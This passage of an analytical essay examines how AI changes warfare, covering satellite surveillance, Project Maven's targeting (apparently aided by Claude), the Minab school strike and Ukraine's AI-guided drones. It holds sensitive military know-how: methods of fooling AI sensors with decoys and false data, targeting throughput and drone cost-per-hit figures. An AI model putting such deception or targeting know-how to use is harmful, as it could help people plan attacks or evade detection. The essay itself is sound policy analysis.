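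AI's largest military effects now seem likely to come sooner than electricity's timetable would suggest, which is around the 2050s. AI runs partly on computers and networks that armed forces already have, whereas electricity needed new power stations and wiring. Ding and Dafoe also note evidence that new technologies are spreading faster. Their estimate concerns the combined effect of many uses, and a single use can arrive much sooner. For example, French forces used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870, and organisations with Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws within months.

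Ding and Dafoe's theory only partly supports the race argument. It suggests that a country with a stronger AI industry could keep its advantage even though anyone can copy a model. But they think a wide pool of engineers who can adapt models to particular military jobs matters more than star researchers or the most advanced technology. Building the next model sooner would do little to produce those engineers.

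### The case that AI changes only the speed of war

Sceptics argue that AI mostly makes existing sensors, weapons and staffs work faster. Software can pick out a tank in a photograph, but a satellite or drone has to take the photograph and a shell or missile has to hit the tank. On this view, AI belongs in the lower half of the scale, with precision weapons and stealth.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) extends the argument to AGI. He distinguishes between two things that AGI might do better than people, which are making smarter decisions and making faster ones. Intelligence has limits in war because the enemy can be unpredictable. If an attacker must choose between two roads and the defender picks one at random to guard, even a perfectly intelligent attacker will run into the guard half the time. Germany's brilliant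 defeat of France in 1940 was also a gamble, since French and British generals could have cut off the advancing army if they had recognised the plan sooner. A better planner could have found the best gamble, but some risk would have remained.

This argument is strongest when both sides have the same information and the same choices. It is weaker if the attacker has hacked the defender's radio and knows which road is clear, or is clever enough that it may notice a third road. Weisiger accepts that AI could be much better than people at hacking, although it could not reliably reach computers cut off from other networks. He also points out that well-prepared defenders can spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

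The advantage of speed has limits. Whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other's main target, so an army that depends on AI-controlled machines must keep replacing them, and its factories may limit it more than its software does. Weisiger thinks many of the benefits of speed will come from AI well short of AGI. If so, the first country to build AGI would gain less over a rival that already has such AI than a comparison with today's armies suggests. Defenders would also benefit from speed, and well-supplied positions might become even harder to attack.

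Sceptics have a useful precedent in the precision weapons of the 1990s. After the Gulf War, many American strategists expected networks of sensors and guided weapons to dominate warfare. In 1996 the strategist Colin Gray predicted that the advantage would fade. *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) reviews his reasons, which were that enemies adapt to tactics that have worked against them, commercial technology spreads quickly, and an army that depends on information is vulnerable when its flow is interrupted. The United States built the system its strategists had imagined, and it worked, but rising costs, imitation, and enemies motivated by religion or ideology limited what it could achieve. All of Gray's reasons apply to AI, which is even more commercial than the technology he wrote about.

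A country can still win several wars with an advantage that fades in 20 years. Precision weapons eventually spread, but too late to help Iraq's army in 1991. The sceptics have a good case against permanent dominance, but a weaker one against a conventional advantage that lasts long enough to win a war.

### When speed becomes a difference in kind

Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, takes the opposite extreme from Weisiger and expects AI that exceeds human ability to cause an immediate and total disruption of strategic thought, probably within a decade. A more modest reply to the sceptics is that improving an existing capability can have a new effect once the improvement passes a threshold. Suppose that a gun crew fires and drives away within five minutes. An enemy that takes ten minutes to return fire hits an empty field, and would still do so if it took six, but at four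 minutes it would destroy the gun. The crew can respond by leaving sooner, but only up to the limit of how fast people and vehicles can move.

Quantity can also have a threshold. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation report, examines how AI might shift the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and defence. On quantity and quality, ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a battle in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones, according to a mathematical model from the First World War era.

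The best-known model of that period is Lanchester's square law. If every unit can attack any enemy unit, a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. To match 950 cheap drones, 100 better ones would each have to be about 90 times as effective, because 9.5² is about 90. AI matters here because 950 drones would otherwise need hundreds of pilots. But under this law the advantage goes to the country that can build the most drones, which may not be the country with the best AI model.

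Mandle considers today's drones evolutionary but thinks fully autonomous swarms could be revolutionary. They would move too fast for human-controlled defences, so only a country with its own swarms could fight them. Swarms would therefore pass the test of being hard to counter cheaply, but they would fail the test of sole possession once the rival had them too.

Pruet and colleagues describe a threshold in how far ahead a planner can look. Many military operations contain traps, moves that look attractive until several decisions later. A planner who can reliably look eight decisions ahead will walk into a trap that closes at the tenth, while an opponent who can look twelve ahead can set it. Looking nine decisions ahead wouldn't help the first planner, but looking ten ahead would reveal the trap. Planning this far ahead is harder in war than in chess because war hides information from the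 players. If a planner predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. More computing power can't fully make up for the missing information.

The other main reply, from Aschenbrenner, is that superintelligence would speed up all military research and so could produce weapons that nobody has yet imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues agree. Pruet and colleagues give the example of AI making undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030. If that happened, then before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would already be 50 years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service. A list of today's weapons that AI improves would leave out this kind of effect.

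Research is only part of the time it takes to field a weapon. Suppose a new aircraft takes four years to design and six to test, manufacture and bring into service. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4, making the whole programme about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant design would leave six years. Suppose a cyberweapon also takes four years to develop, but only six months to test and deploy. The same speed-up cuts the total from 4.5 years to 0.9, making the programme five times as fast. AI is therefore likely to bring sudden leaps first in weapons made mostly of software, unless it also speeds up manufacturing and testing.

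## Satellite surveillance and what AI adds to it

It is hardest to show that AI gives armed forces something distinct in satellite surveillance, because the United States and China already watch each other from orbit and know where the other keeps its air bases, shipyards and missile silos. AI can analyze satellite images much faster than people can, but this adds capability only when a country learns something it would otherwise have missed or learned too late.

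### Corona and the missile gap

When satellites were new, they gave one country something that existing technology could not. In the late 1950s many Americans believed there was a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sooner and in greater numbers than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts were treating the claim as fact.

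They had few ways of checking it. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and for most of the decade Western agencies had no spies with access to the missile programme. The American U-2 spy plane photographed the main test sites, but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months during the controversy, partly because of Soviet complaints. The flights ended for good after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

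Corona, the first American spy satellite, took photographs on film and dropped the film to Earth in a capsule, and an aircraft caught the capsule by its parachute. It first succeeded in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history that the CIA released, reports that this mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

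The Americans needed wide coverage to show that the Soviet Union had only a few missile sites. A single photograph can show that a site exists, but showing that there are no others requires looking everywhere they could be. In April 1960 a group of intelligence officers concluded that the Soviet Union had just one operational ICBM site, its test range in Kazakhstan, but they could not yet rule out others. Over the next year Corona photographed one suspected site after another, and analysts found that these either had no missiles or were in an early stage of construction.

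On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the Air Force dissented. The estimate is available from the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). A CIA memorandum from that May, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives each agency's forecasts from a year earlier.

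| Agency | 1960 forecast for mid-1961 | September 1961 figure for 1961 | 1960 forecast for mid-1963 | September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force | 200 | About 50 | 700 | About 250 |
| CIA | 150 | 10–25 | 400 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 10–25 | 200 | 75–125 |

Even the lowest forecast for 1961 was at least twice the new figure, and the Air Force's was at least eight times as high. The gap favoured the United States in 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

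Corona therefore gave Washington a real advantage. Aircraft could photograph a single site, but they could not safely cover a whole hostile country. Bird and Bird think that the new estimate exposed Khrushchev's bluff just as the Berlin crisis was peaking, and that it gave the Pentagon its first sound basis in over seven years for deciding which weapons to buy. The advantage was not decisive, because knowing where the missiles were did not make it safe to attack them. The United States also soon lost its monopoly on spy satellites, as the Soviet Union was flying its own by 1962.

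Evidence against the missile gap also came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. In the spring of 1961 he reported that Khrushchev had only a very small number of working ICBMs. The satellite photographs confirmed his report, which would otherwise have rested on his word alone.

The missile gap is also a warning for anyone afraid of falling behind in AI. Bad estimates of Soviet missile numbers led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The highest estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a large Soviet threat. The Army and Navy came closer to the truth, but probably not because they knew more. Nobody had much evidence for any of the forecasts, and both services competed with the Air Force for money, so they had reasons to prefer a low number.

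Still, the fear had some basis, though it was premature. In their September estimate, the agencies expected the Soviet force to grow several-fold within two years, and the Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs by about 1969. Better surveillance can also show that a rival is as strong as people feared. New evidence confirmed an earlier estimate that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

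AI is harder to count than missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show how good the models inside it are, so outsiders have to rely on tests of the models that companies release. According to Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), the CIA was already concerned about Soviet advances in artificial intelligence in 1964.

### Surveillance in 2026

For decades, only a few governments had good satellite images, but companies now sell them. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, anyone could see the damage to Iranian bases in commercial images, as Michigan Public's *Satellite images provide view inside Iran at war* (2026) reported. Such images also made it harder for the United States to hide its own losses. *The Washington Post* reviewed images taken up to 14 April and found that Iran had hit scores of targets at American sites that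 earlier counts had missed, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026).

Clouds and darkness used to give armies regular chances to move unseen. Synthetic aperture radar removes much of that protection. A radar satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes as it moves, and a computer combines them as if one very large antenna had received them all. Most radar satellites fly a few hundred kilometres up, where they can make sharp images but pass out of sight of any one place within minutes.

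In August 2023 China launched a radar satellite, Ludi Tance-4, into geosynchronous orbit. A satellite at that height, about 36,000 km, orbits once per rotation of the Earth, so it stays over the same region. The Star's *China declassifies tech of world’s first high orbit radar satellite, worrying US* (2025) reported that the satellite has a permanent view of a third of the Earth's surface. No other country has a radar satellite in this orbit, according to CSIS's *No Place to Hide*. WMO's *Ludi-Tance 4 01A*, an entry in the UN weather agency's satellite database, lists the satellite's purposes as land observation and disaster monitoring.

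It can also follow ships. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the satellite had tracked a Japanese-flagged oil tanker near the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, and that three such satellites might cover the whole globe. The tanker was about 340 metres long and 60 wide, comparable to an aircraft carrier. The satellite's resolution is 20 metres, so the ship would be about 17 pixels long and three wide. A missile truck 20 metres long would not fill one pixel. It might show up as a bright dot, but an ordinary lorry might show up as one too.

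The Chinese scientists needed a new algorithm to separate the moving ship's faint echo from the echoes of the waves. Better software can therefore help a satellite already in orbit detect more. But the scientists acknowledged that atmospheric interference and uncertainty about the satellite's exact position also cause errors in locating a ship, and better image recognition would not remove those errors.

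MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, China, became the best-known example of AI applied to satellite images. In the last days before the Iran war, it published images of American forces across the Middle East, with Chinese labels identifying aircraft and missile defences and giving their locations. One image showed about 11 F-22 stealth fighters at an Israeli air base, and others covered bases in Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Jordan and Bahrain. The company had fewer than 200 employees, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*.

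*China's high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* (Aris, 2026) describes a labelled image of more than a dozen American aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, which Iran later struck. In April, officials at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told ABC News that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using data from the Chinese company MizarVision to improve its targeting, according to *China's AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns* (Khomenko). The United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese companies, Earth Eye and Chang Guang Satellite, according to The Space Review.

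Nobody has established where MizarVision got its images. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Vantor, an American company, says it sells no images to Chinese customers. Planet Labs, also American, said it had checked that the wartime images did not come from its satellites. Airbus did not reply.

It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. A trained analyst can recognise an F-22 in a sharp photograph without AI, and Iran had known for years where the American bases were. The valuable information was which aircraft were there that week, and it came from the satellite images. AI probably let a small company label many bases quickly and made the images useful to people without trained analysts. The trade publication Army Recognition calls the result "near-military-grade targeting capability", which goes further than the public evidence supports. An image shows where aircraft were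 when the satellite passed, and they may have left by the time a missile arrives. Nobody has shown how many Iranian strikes would have missed without MizarVision's labels, and Iran may have had Russian images as well.

Even so, the United States can no longer count on being the only side in a war with good satellite imagery. Washington can press American companies to withhold images, and Vantor says it limits requests for images of areas where American and allied forces are operating. But Washington has much less power over Chinese companies. Scharre (2026) argues more broadly that because smaller states can now afford drones and AI, these technologies will not give the United States the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons.

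The two sides were unequal even though both had satellite images. The United States had far more weapons to aim at what it saw, along with Maven, which combines satellite and drone images with radar and communications signals, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. But a better American AI model would not have kept MizarVision's images off the internet, and the spread of surveillance does more harm to countries that fight from large bases abroad, as the United States does, than to countries that can scatter their forces at home.

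### When faster reading helps

The 1961 photographs showed that most, if not all, of the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles were at fixed sites, not in mobile units as American analysts had thought. Corona's film took days to arrive, which mattered little for fixed sites, but a launcher on a truck is much harder to find because it can move in the meantime.

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives off at 50 km/h in an unknown direction, and an hour passes before anyone finishes reading the image. The launcher could be anywhere within 50 km of its position in the image. The area to search is π(vt)², where v is the launcher's speed and t is the time it has been driving, which here gives about 7,850 square km. Roads and mountains would make the real area smaller.

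Now suppose AI reads the image instantly. If analysts had needed 50 of the 60 minutes to read it, only ten minutes of delay remain, and the area falls to about 220 square km, a 36th of what it was. But if 50 of the minutes were spent waiting for the satellite to send the image down, AI saves only the other ten, and the area is still about 5,450 square km. AI therefore adds most when reading the image is the slow step.

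A weapon can also miss a launcher that has been found, because the launcher keeps driving during the 20 minutes the table adds for the weapon to arrive.

| Case | Area when the reading is finished | Area when the weapon arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 7,850 square km | 13,960 square km |
| Instant reading, where analysts had been the slow step | 220 square km | 1,960 square km |
| Instant reading, where the wait for the image is the slow step | 5,450 square km | 10,690 square km |

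In the better case for AI, the advantage shrinks from 36-fold to about sevenfold when the weapon's flight time is included. A faster weapon, or one that can search for the launcher on arrival, might help more than any further improvement in reading images.

AI can shorten the other delays. Software on board a satellite could pick out the launcher and send down its coordinates instead of a large image, and software on the ground could choose which satellite should look next. But reducing the time when no satellite is overhead takes more satellites. A country that spent its money on a better model instead could still get its images too late, however well the model interpreted them.

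Continuous surveillance would work better than any of these methods, because a launcher would never have an hour unobserved. Ludi Tance-4 can observe continuously but cannot identify a truck. Satellites in low orbit can, but each soon passes over the horizon, so continuous coverage would in principle require enough of them passing over in succession. A country that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would need to find nearly every launcher at the same time. Weisiger notes that even military AGI would not protect a country from nuclear weapons as long as hiding them is easier than finding them.

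### Hiding with AI

The example assumes that the launcher's crew does nothing but drive. In a RAND report on future warfare, Burdette and six colleagues consider an enemy who also uses AI to hide. They ask how the contest between hiding and finding would change if human thinking were no longer a bottleneck. The report is a conceptual exercise and includes no field trial. Assuming away the bottleneck of human thinking is generous to AI, so any limit that remains is one that a smarter model would not remove.

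They found that AI would help hiders as well as finders. ScienceBlog describes what they call "fog of war machines", software that plans deception. It could run swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic, and move troops when no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real forces on purpose to make the enemy doubt everything else. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, but AI could make deception routine.

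A made-up example shows why decoys can defeat software that reads images quickly. Suppose the software checks 10,000 images a day, five of which show a launcher. If it flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other images, it produces between four and five correct alarms and about 100 false ones. The software is still a great help, since analysts have to look at about 105 images instead of 10,000 and can probably dismiss most of the false alarms quickly. Now suppose the enemy sets out 50 decoys that fool both the software and the analysts as reliably as real launchers do. The software flags 45 of them, so once the analysts have dismissed the other false alarms, only about one in 11 of those left is a real launcher. An attacker would need 11 weapons for each launcher it hit, however fast the software read the images.

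The RAND researchers give two reasons why a better system for finding targets might not solve the problem. The first is that combining reports from many sensors into a single picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. This is the weaker reason, because air traffic systems routinely match radar echoes to aircraft, and a good approximate answer is often enough. It has more force in war, where an enemy may deliberately create the difficult cases.

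Their other reason, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have, is much harder to overcome. If a launcher stays in a tunnel while the satellite passes, the image won't show it. AI can still make a good guess from other evidence, such as tyre tracks or fuel deliveries, but the enemy can hide or fake those too.

Before India's nuclear tests of May 1998, Indian engineers worked mostly at night and put their equipment back in its usual place before American satellites came over, so for weeks the pictures showed little out of the ordinary. According to newspaper reports, a satellite did photograph the final preparations a few hours before the first explosions, but no analyst looked at the pictures in time. AI might well have spotted these preparations in time, but it would have had little to find in the earlier pictures.

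Armies are already preparing to deceive AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops learn to change the way vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's software misidentifies them. They also train to feed false data into the opponent's systems and to notice when their own software is wrong. War on the Rocks pointed out in 2019 that fake-detection software needs genuine examples for comparison, and that an army can make those scarce by adding signs of forgery to its real radio traffic.

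The RAND result is a good reason to doubt that AI will leave armies nowhere to hide, but it doesn't show that hiders will win. A good decoy has to look right to a camera, give off the right heat and return the right radar echo, and each extra sensor makes it more expensive. Planning a deception also requires knowing what the enemy can see, so missing information limits the hider as well as the seeker. A satellite that watches an area continuously, like Ludi Tance-4, leaves no gap in which to move, although at 20-metre resolution a cheap metal reflector could pass for a vehicle. Which side gains more will probably depend on the target. An air base cannot hide, a ship at sea can hide only with difficulty, and a truck in a forest has many ways to hide.

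Some information is not visible from above. Mulligan, who used to work for the CIA, argues that human spies will still matter in an age of AI. In 1961 Corona satellites could photograph a launch site, but it took a spy, Penkovsky, to report that senior Soviet generals thought their first ICBM was a failure.

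## AI in conventional war

After an army finds a target, its staff must decide whether it is worth hitting, choose a weapon, check that the attack is lawful and pass on the order. The US armed forces have used AI for a growing share of this work since 2017. In Ukraine, AI also steers some weapons.

### Maven, from drone footage to Iran

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had more drone footage than they could watch, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Google supplied the first software but did not renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir later took over. Early Maven relied on computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures. Today's Maven Smart System combines data from more than 150 sources, ranks targets and suggests ways to attack them, recently with help from Anthropic's Claude.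 More than 100,000 people now use it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, September 2026).

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven was helping American forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, but it could not tell who was inside. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, and two men died. A survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

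Shabibi also compared strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived and found that civilian harm had increased. The number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so the increase may have other causes, such as the looser rules for air strikes there that President Trump approved in March 2017.

American forces could once process fewer than 100 targets a day, but computer vision raised that to 1,000 and adding Claude raised it to 5,000, according to an official at the agency that analyses satellite images for the Pentagon (Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). In exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*.

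American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said this was double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026). But planners had prepared the first day's targets before the war began, and the pace then dropped. The average over the first 38 days was about 340 targets a day, lower than the daily averages in two earlier wars.

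| Campaign | Attacks | Length | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, 1991 | Over 40,000 strikes | 43 days | Over 900 |
| Iraq, 2003 | About 20,000 aim points | 30 days | About 660 |
| Iran, 2026 | Over 13,000 targets | 38 days | About 340 |

These counts measure different things. A single target, such as an air base, can have dozens of aim points, and the 1991 figure includes repeated attacks on the same target. The table also does not account for how many aircraft took part. It does not show that the Iran campaign was slower, but it gives no sign that AI let the United States sustain a faster rate of bombing than before.

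At 5,000 targets a day, Maven could have processed the whole campaign's targets in under three days, so something else must have limited the campaign, probably the supply of aircraft, missiles and worthwhile targets. This matters for the race argument because the frontier model, Claude, raised Maven's capacity from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, when the older software could already process targets about three times as fast as American forces hit them. The extra capacity would be more useful in a war with China, which has far more targets.

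### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that weapons analysts then identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who doubted Iran's death toll and accused Iran of using civilians as shields, because the school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The dispute is now about why American forces chose the building and whether AI was to blame.

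The school stood on land that had once been part of the compound. By 2017 walls separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school therefore went into Maven as a military site.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials involved in it told reporters it found that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for finding such errors and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and nobody from that staff reviewed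 the site.

Outdated records caused similar mistakes before AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had relied on old maps. The Minab strike could therefore probably have happened without AI, but AI may have made it more likely. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, leaving less time for someone to notice the mistake. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, warned in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions.

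If one in every 500 entries in a target database is badly out of date, a force that hits 50 targets a day will act on an outdated entry about once every ten days, and can correct its procedures after the first mistake. A force that hits 1,000 targets a day will make about two such mistakes on the first day.

### What the faster targeting achieved

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son replaced him. Over the next 39 days Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). The main campaign stopped on 8 April. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tanker crews dared to use the Strait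 of Hormuz.

Iran had nothing like Maven and kept fighting, although Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that a system that shortens an attack from hours to seconds makes an enemy obsolete. A crew with a hidden launcher and standing orders can fire without reacting to anything, so Iran did not need to make decisions faster than the Americans. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

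AI is at most partly to blame for this, because bombing alone has rarely brought down a government and a slower campaign would probably have failed too. Speed would matter more in a war where targets are exposed only briefly. For example, if an invasion fleet were crossing the Taiwan Strait, hitting 1,000 targets on the first day could decide the outcome.

### Drones that guide themselves

Ukraine offers better evidence of what AI adds to a weapon because only some of its drones have AI guidance. Most of its attack drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Jamming often breaks the radio link before the drone reaches its target. With AI guidance, the pilot marks the target on a screen, and onboard software tracks it and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

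CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukrainian forces can then often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300, according to Steckler. If the drone itself costs $500, the midpoints of the CSIS ranges give:

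- **Without AI:** $500 ÷ 0.15, or about $3,300 per hit.
- **With AI:** $800 ÷ 0.75, or about $1,070 per hit.

On these assumptions, AI lets Ukraine hit about three times as many targets for the same money. AI guidance also cuts training to between half an hour and a day, which helps an army short of skilled pilots.

The real gain could be smaller. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, who had reasons to praise the technology, and it noted that a "hit" could mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. Both armies also defeat jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's signals instead of radio. Compared with those drones, the main advantages of AI are that the pilot needs less skill and there is no cable to snag or run out.

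In September 2026 Ukraine held its first large trial of automatic guidance under a single set of rules. Drones from seven manufacturers each had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with no help from the pilot, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a report on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. A manufacturer passed if its drones hit the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and six of the seven passed. A drone that hits 75% of the time would have about an 84% chance of passing, so six passes out of seven fits the CSIS estimate. The trial doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because no pilots flew the same course by hand.

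AI guidance is still spreading. Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024, ordering 10,000 in a year when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. The defence ministry said in September 2026 that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but the report gave no totals.

Longer-range drones may be a bigger change. Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away, where they find and attack Russian supply vehicles by themselves, according to Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026). Attacking moving lorries at that distance used to require aircraft or expensive missiles. People still choose the area, and a Ukrainian expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that a drone left to fly 200 km by itself could make an error on the way and endanger civilians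 or its own side.

Ground robots depend more on people. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Operators had controlled the ground robots by hand in a similar attack in 2024. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) did not report what it called the first combat mission by a ground robot under AI control until December 2026.

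### Why Ukraine stayed a war of attrition

Schmidt and a co-author (2025) wrote that drones cause 80% of Russian casualties and 90% of Russian losses of tanks and armoured vehicles. Schmidt invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine. Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence about AI, because human pilots steered nearly all of those drones. It is also unclear why such an effective weapon has not ended the war.

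Drones make it hard to attack, because troops have to gather before they can break through a defended line and drones watch the front day and night. Foreign Affairs' *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* explains that each side can spot such a gathering within minutes. AI that improves a drone's aim makes gathering even more dangerous, so it may help the defender more than the attacker.

The rest of the answer has little to do with drones. The airpower analyst Justin Bronk pointed out in Foreign Affairs that neither side controls the air and that both lost many of their best armoured units early in the war. Since mid-2023 they have had to send small groups of infantry through minefields against fixed defences. An army with working air power and fresh armoured divisions might use the same drones much more effectively.

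George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War thinks the war in Ukraine is "not a stalemate", because Ukraine's drones are pushing Russian supplies farther from the front. This could eventually weaken the Russian army enough for Ukraine to break through. For now, though, the tactic is another form of attrition, and Russia can use it too. Both countries' drones carry the same Nvidia processors, which Russia buys through intermediaries.

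### When numbers beat quality

Attrition favours the side that can replace its losses. Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because doubling a force doubles its fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets.

Burdette and his RAND colleagues used the law to compare 300 excellent robotic jets with 950 cheaper drones. The jets destroy nine drones for every jet lost.

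- **Jets:** 9 × 300² = 810,000
- **Drones:** 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win. If J is the number of jets still flying and D the number of drones, the law implies that D² − 9J² stays constant. It starts at 92,500, so about 304 drones are left when the last jet is shot down.

RAND considers a ninefold advantage in quality about as large as anyone has achieved against a capable enemy. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 in 1945, but under the law, three P-51s for every Me 262 would have cancelled it. Peacetime planners have often preferred quality because a larger force cost more, but AI could change that by removing the pilot. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that China's J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental Valkyrie would. At that price, 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

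The same law can be used to estimate the advantage of a better AI model. If one side's new model makes each of its weapons 50% more effective, the other side needs about 22% more weapons to restore the balance, because √1.5 is about 1.22. A country with larger factories could therefore make up for a moderately worse model. But if AI made each weapon five times as effective, as the Ukrainian hit rates suggest, the enemy would need about 2.2 times as many.

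RAND's example depends heavily on the formula squaring the number of aircraft. If the battle broke up into separate duels, the numbers would not be squared, and the jets would win by 2,700 to 950. Even with an exponent of 1.9 instead of 2, the jets would come out slightly ahead. The formula also leaves out hiding, surprise, retreat and range. Jets might destroy the drones on the ground or fire from beyond the drones' range, and many cheap drones could not fly far enough to reach a battle across the western Pacific.

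Burdette and his colleagues also considered whether AI would let one headquarters direct everything. They expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to achieve them, because headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not, and smarter AI at either end does not change that. They advise the US armed forces to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and resistance to cyberattack.

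The United States is weakest in mass. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. The Pentagon plans to have 340,000 by 2027, but the Chinese company DJI dominates the commercial market that small drones depend on. Ferguson (2026) writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that the United States has fallen far behind China in drones and robots. If RAND is right about numbers, China could gain more from AI than a comparison of the two countries' models would suggest.

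### Does AI level the field?

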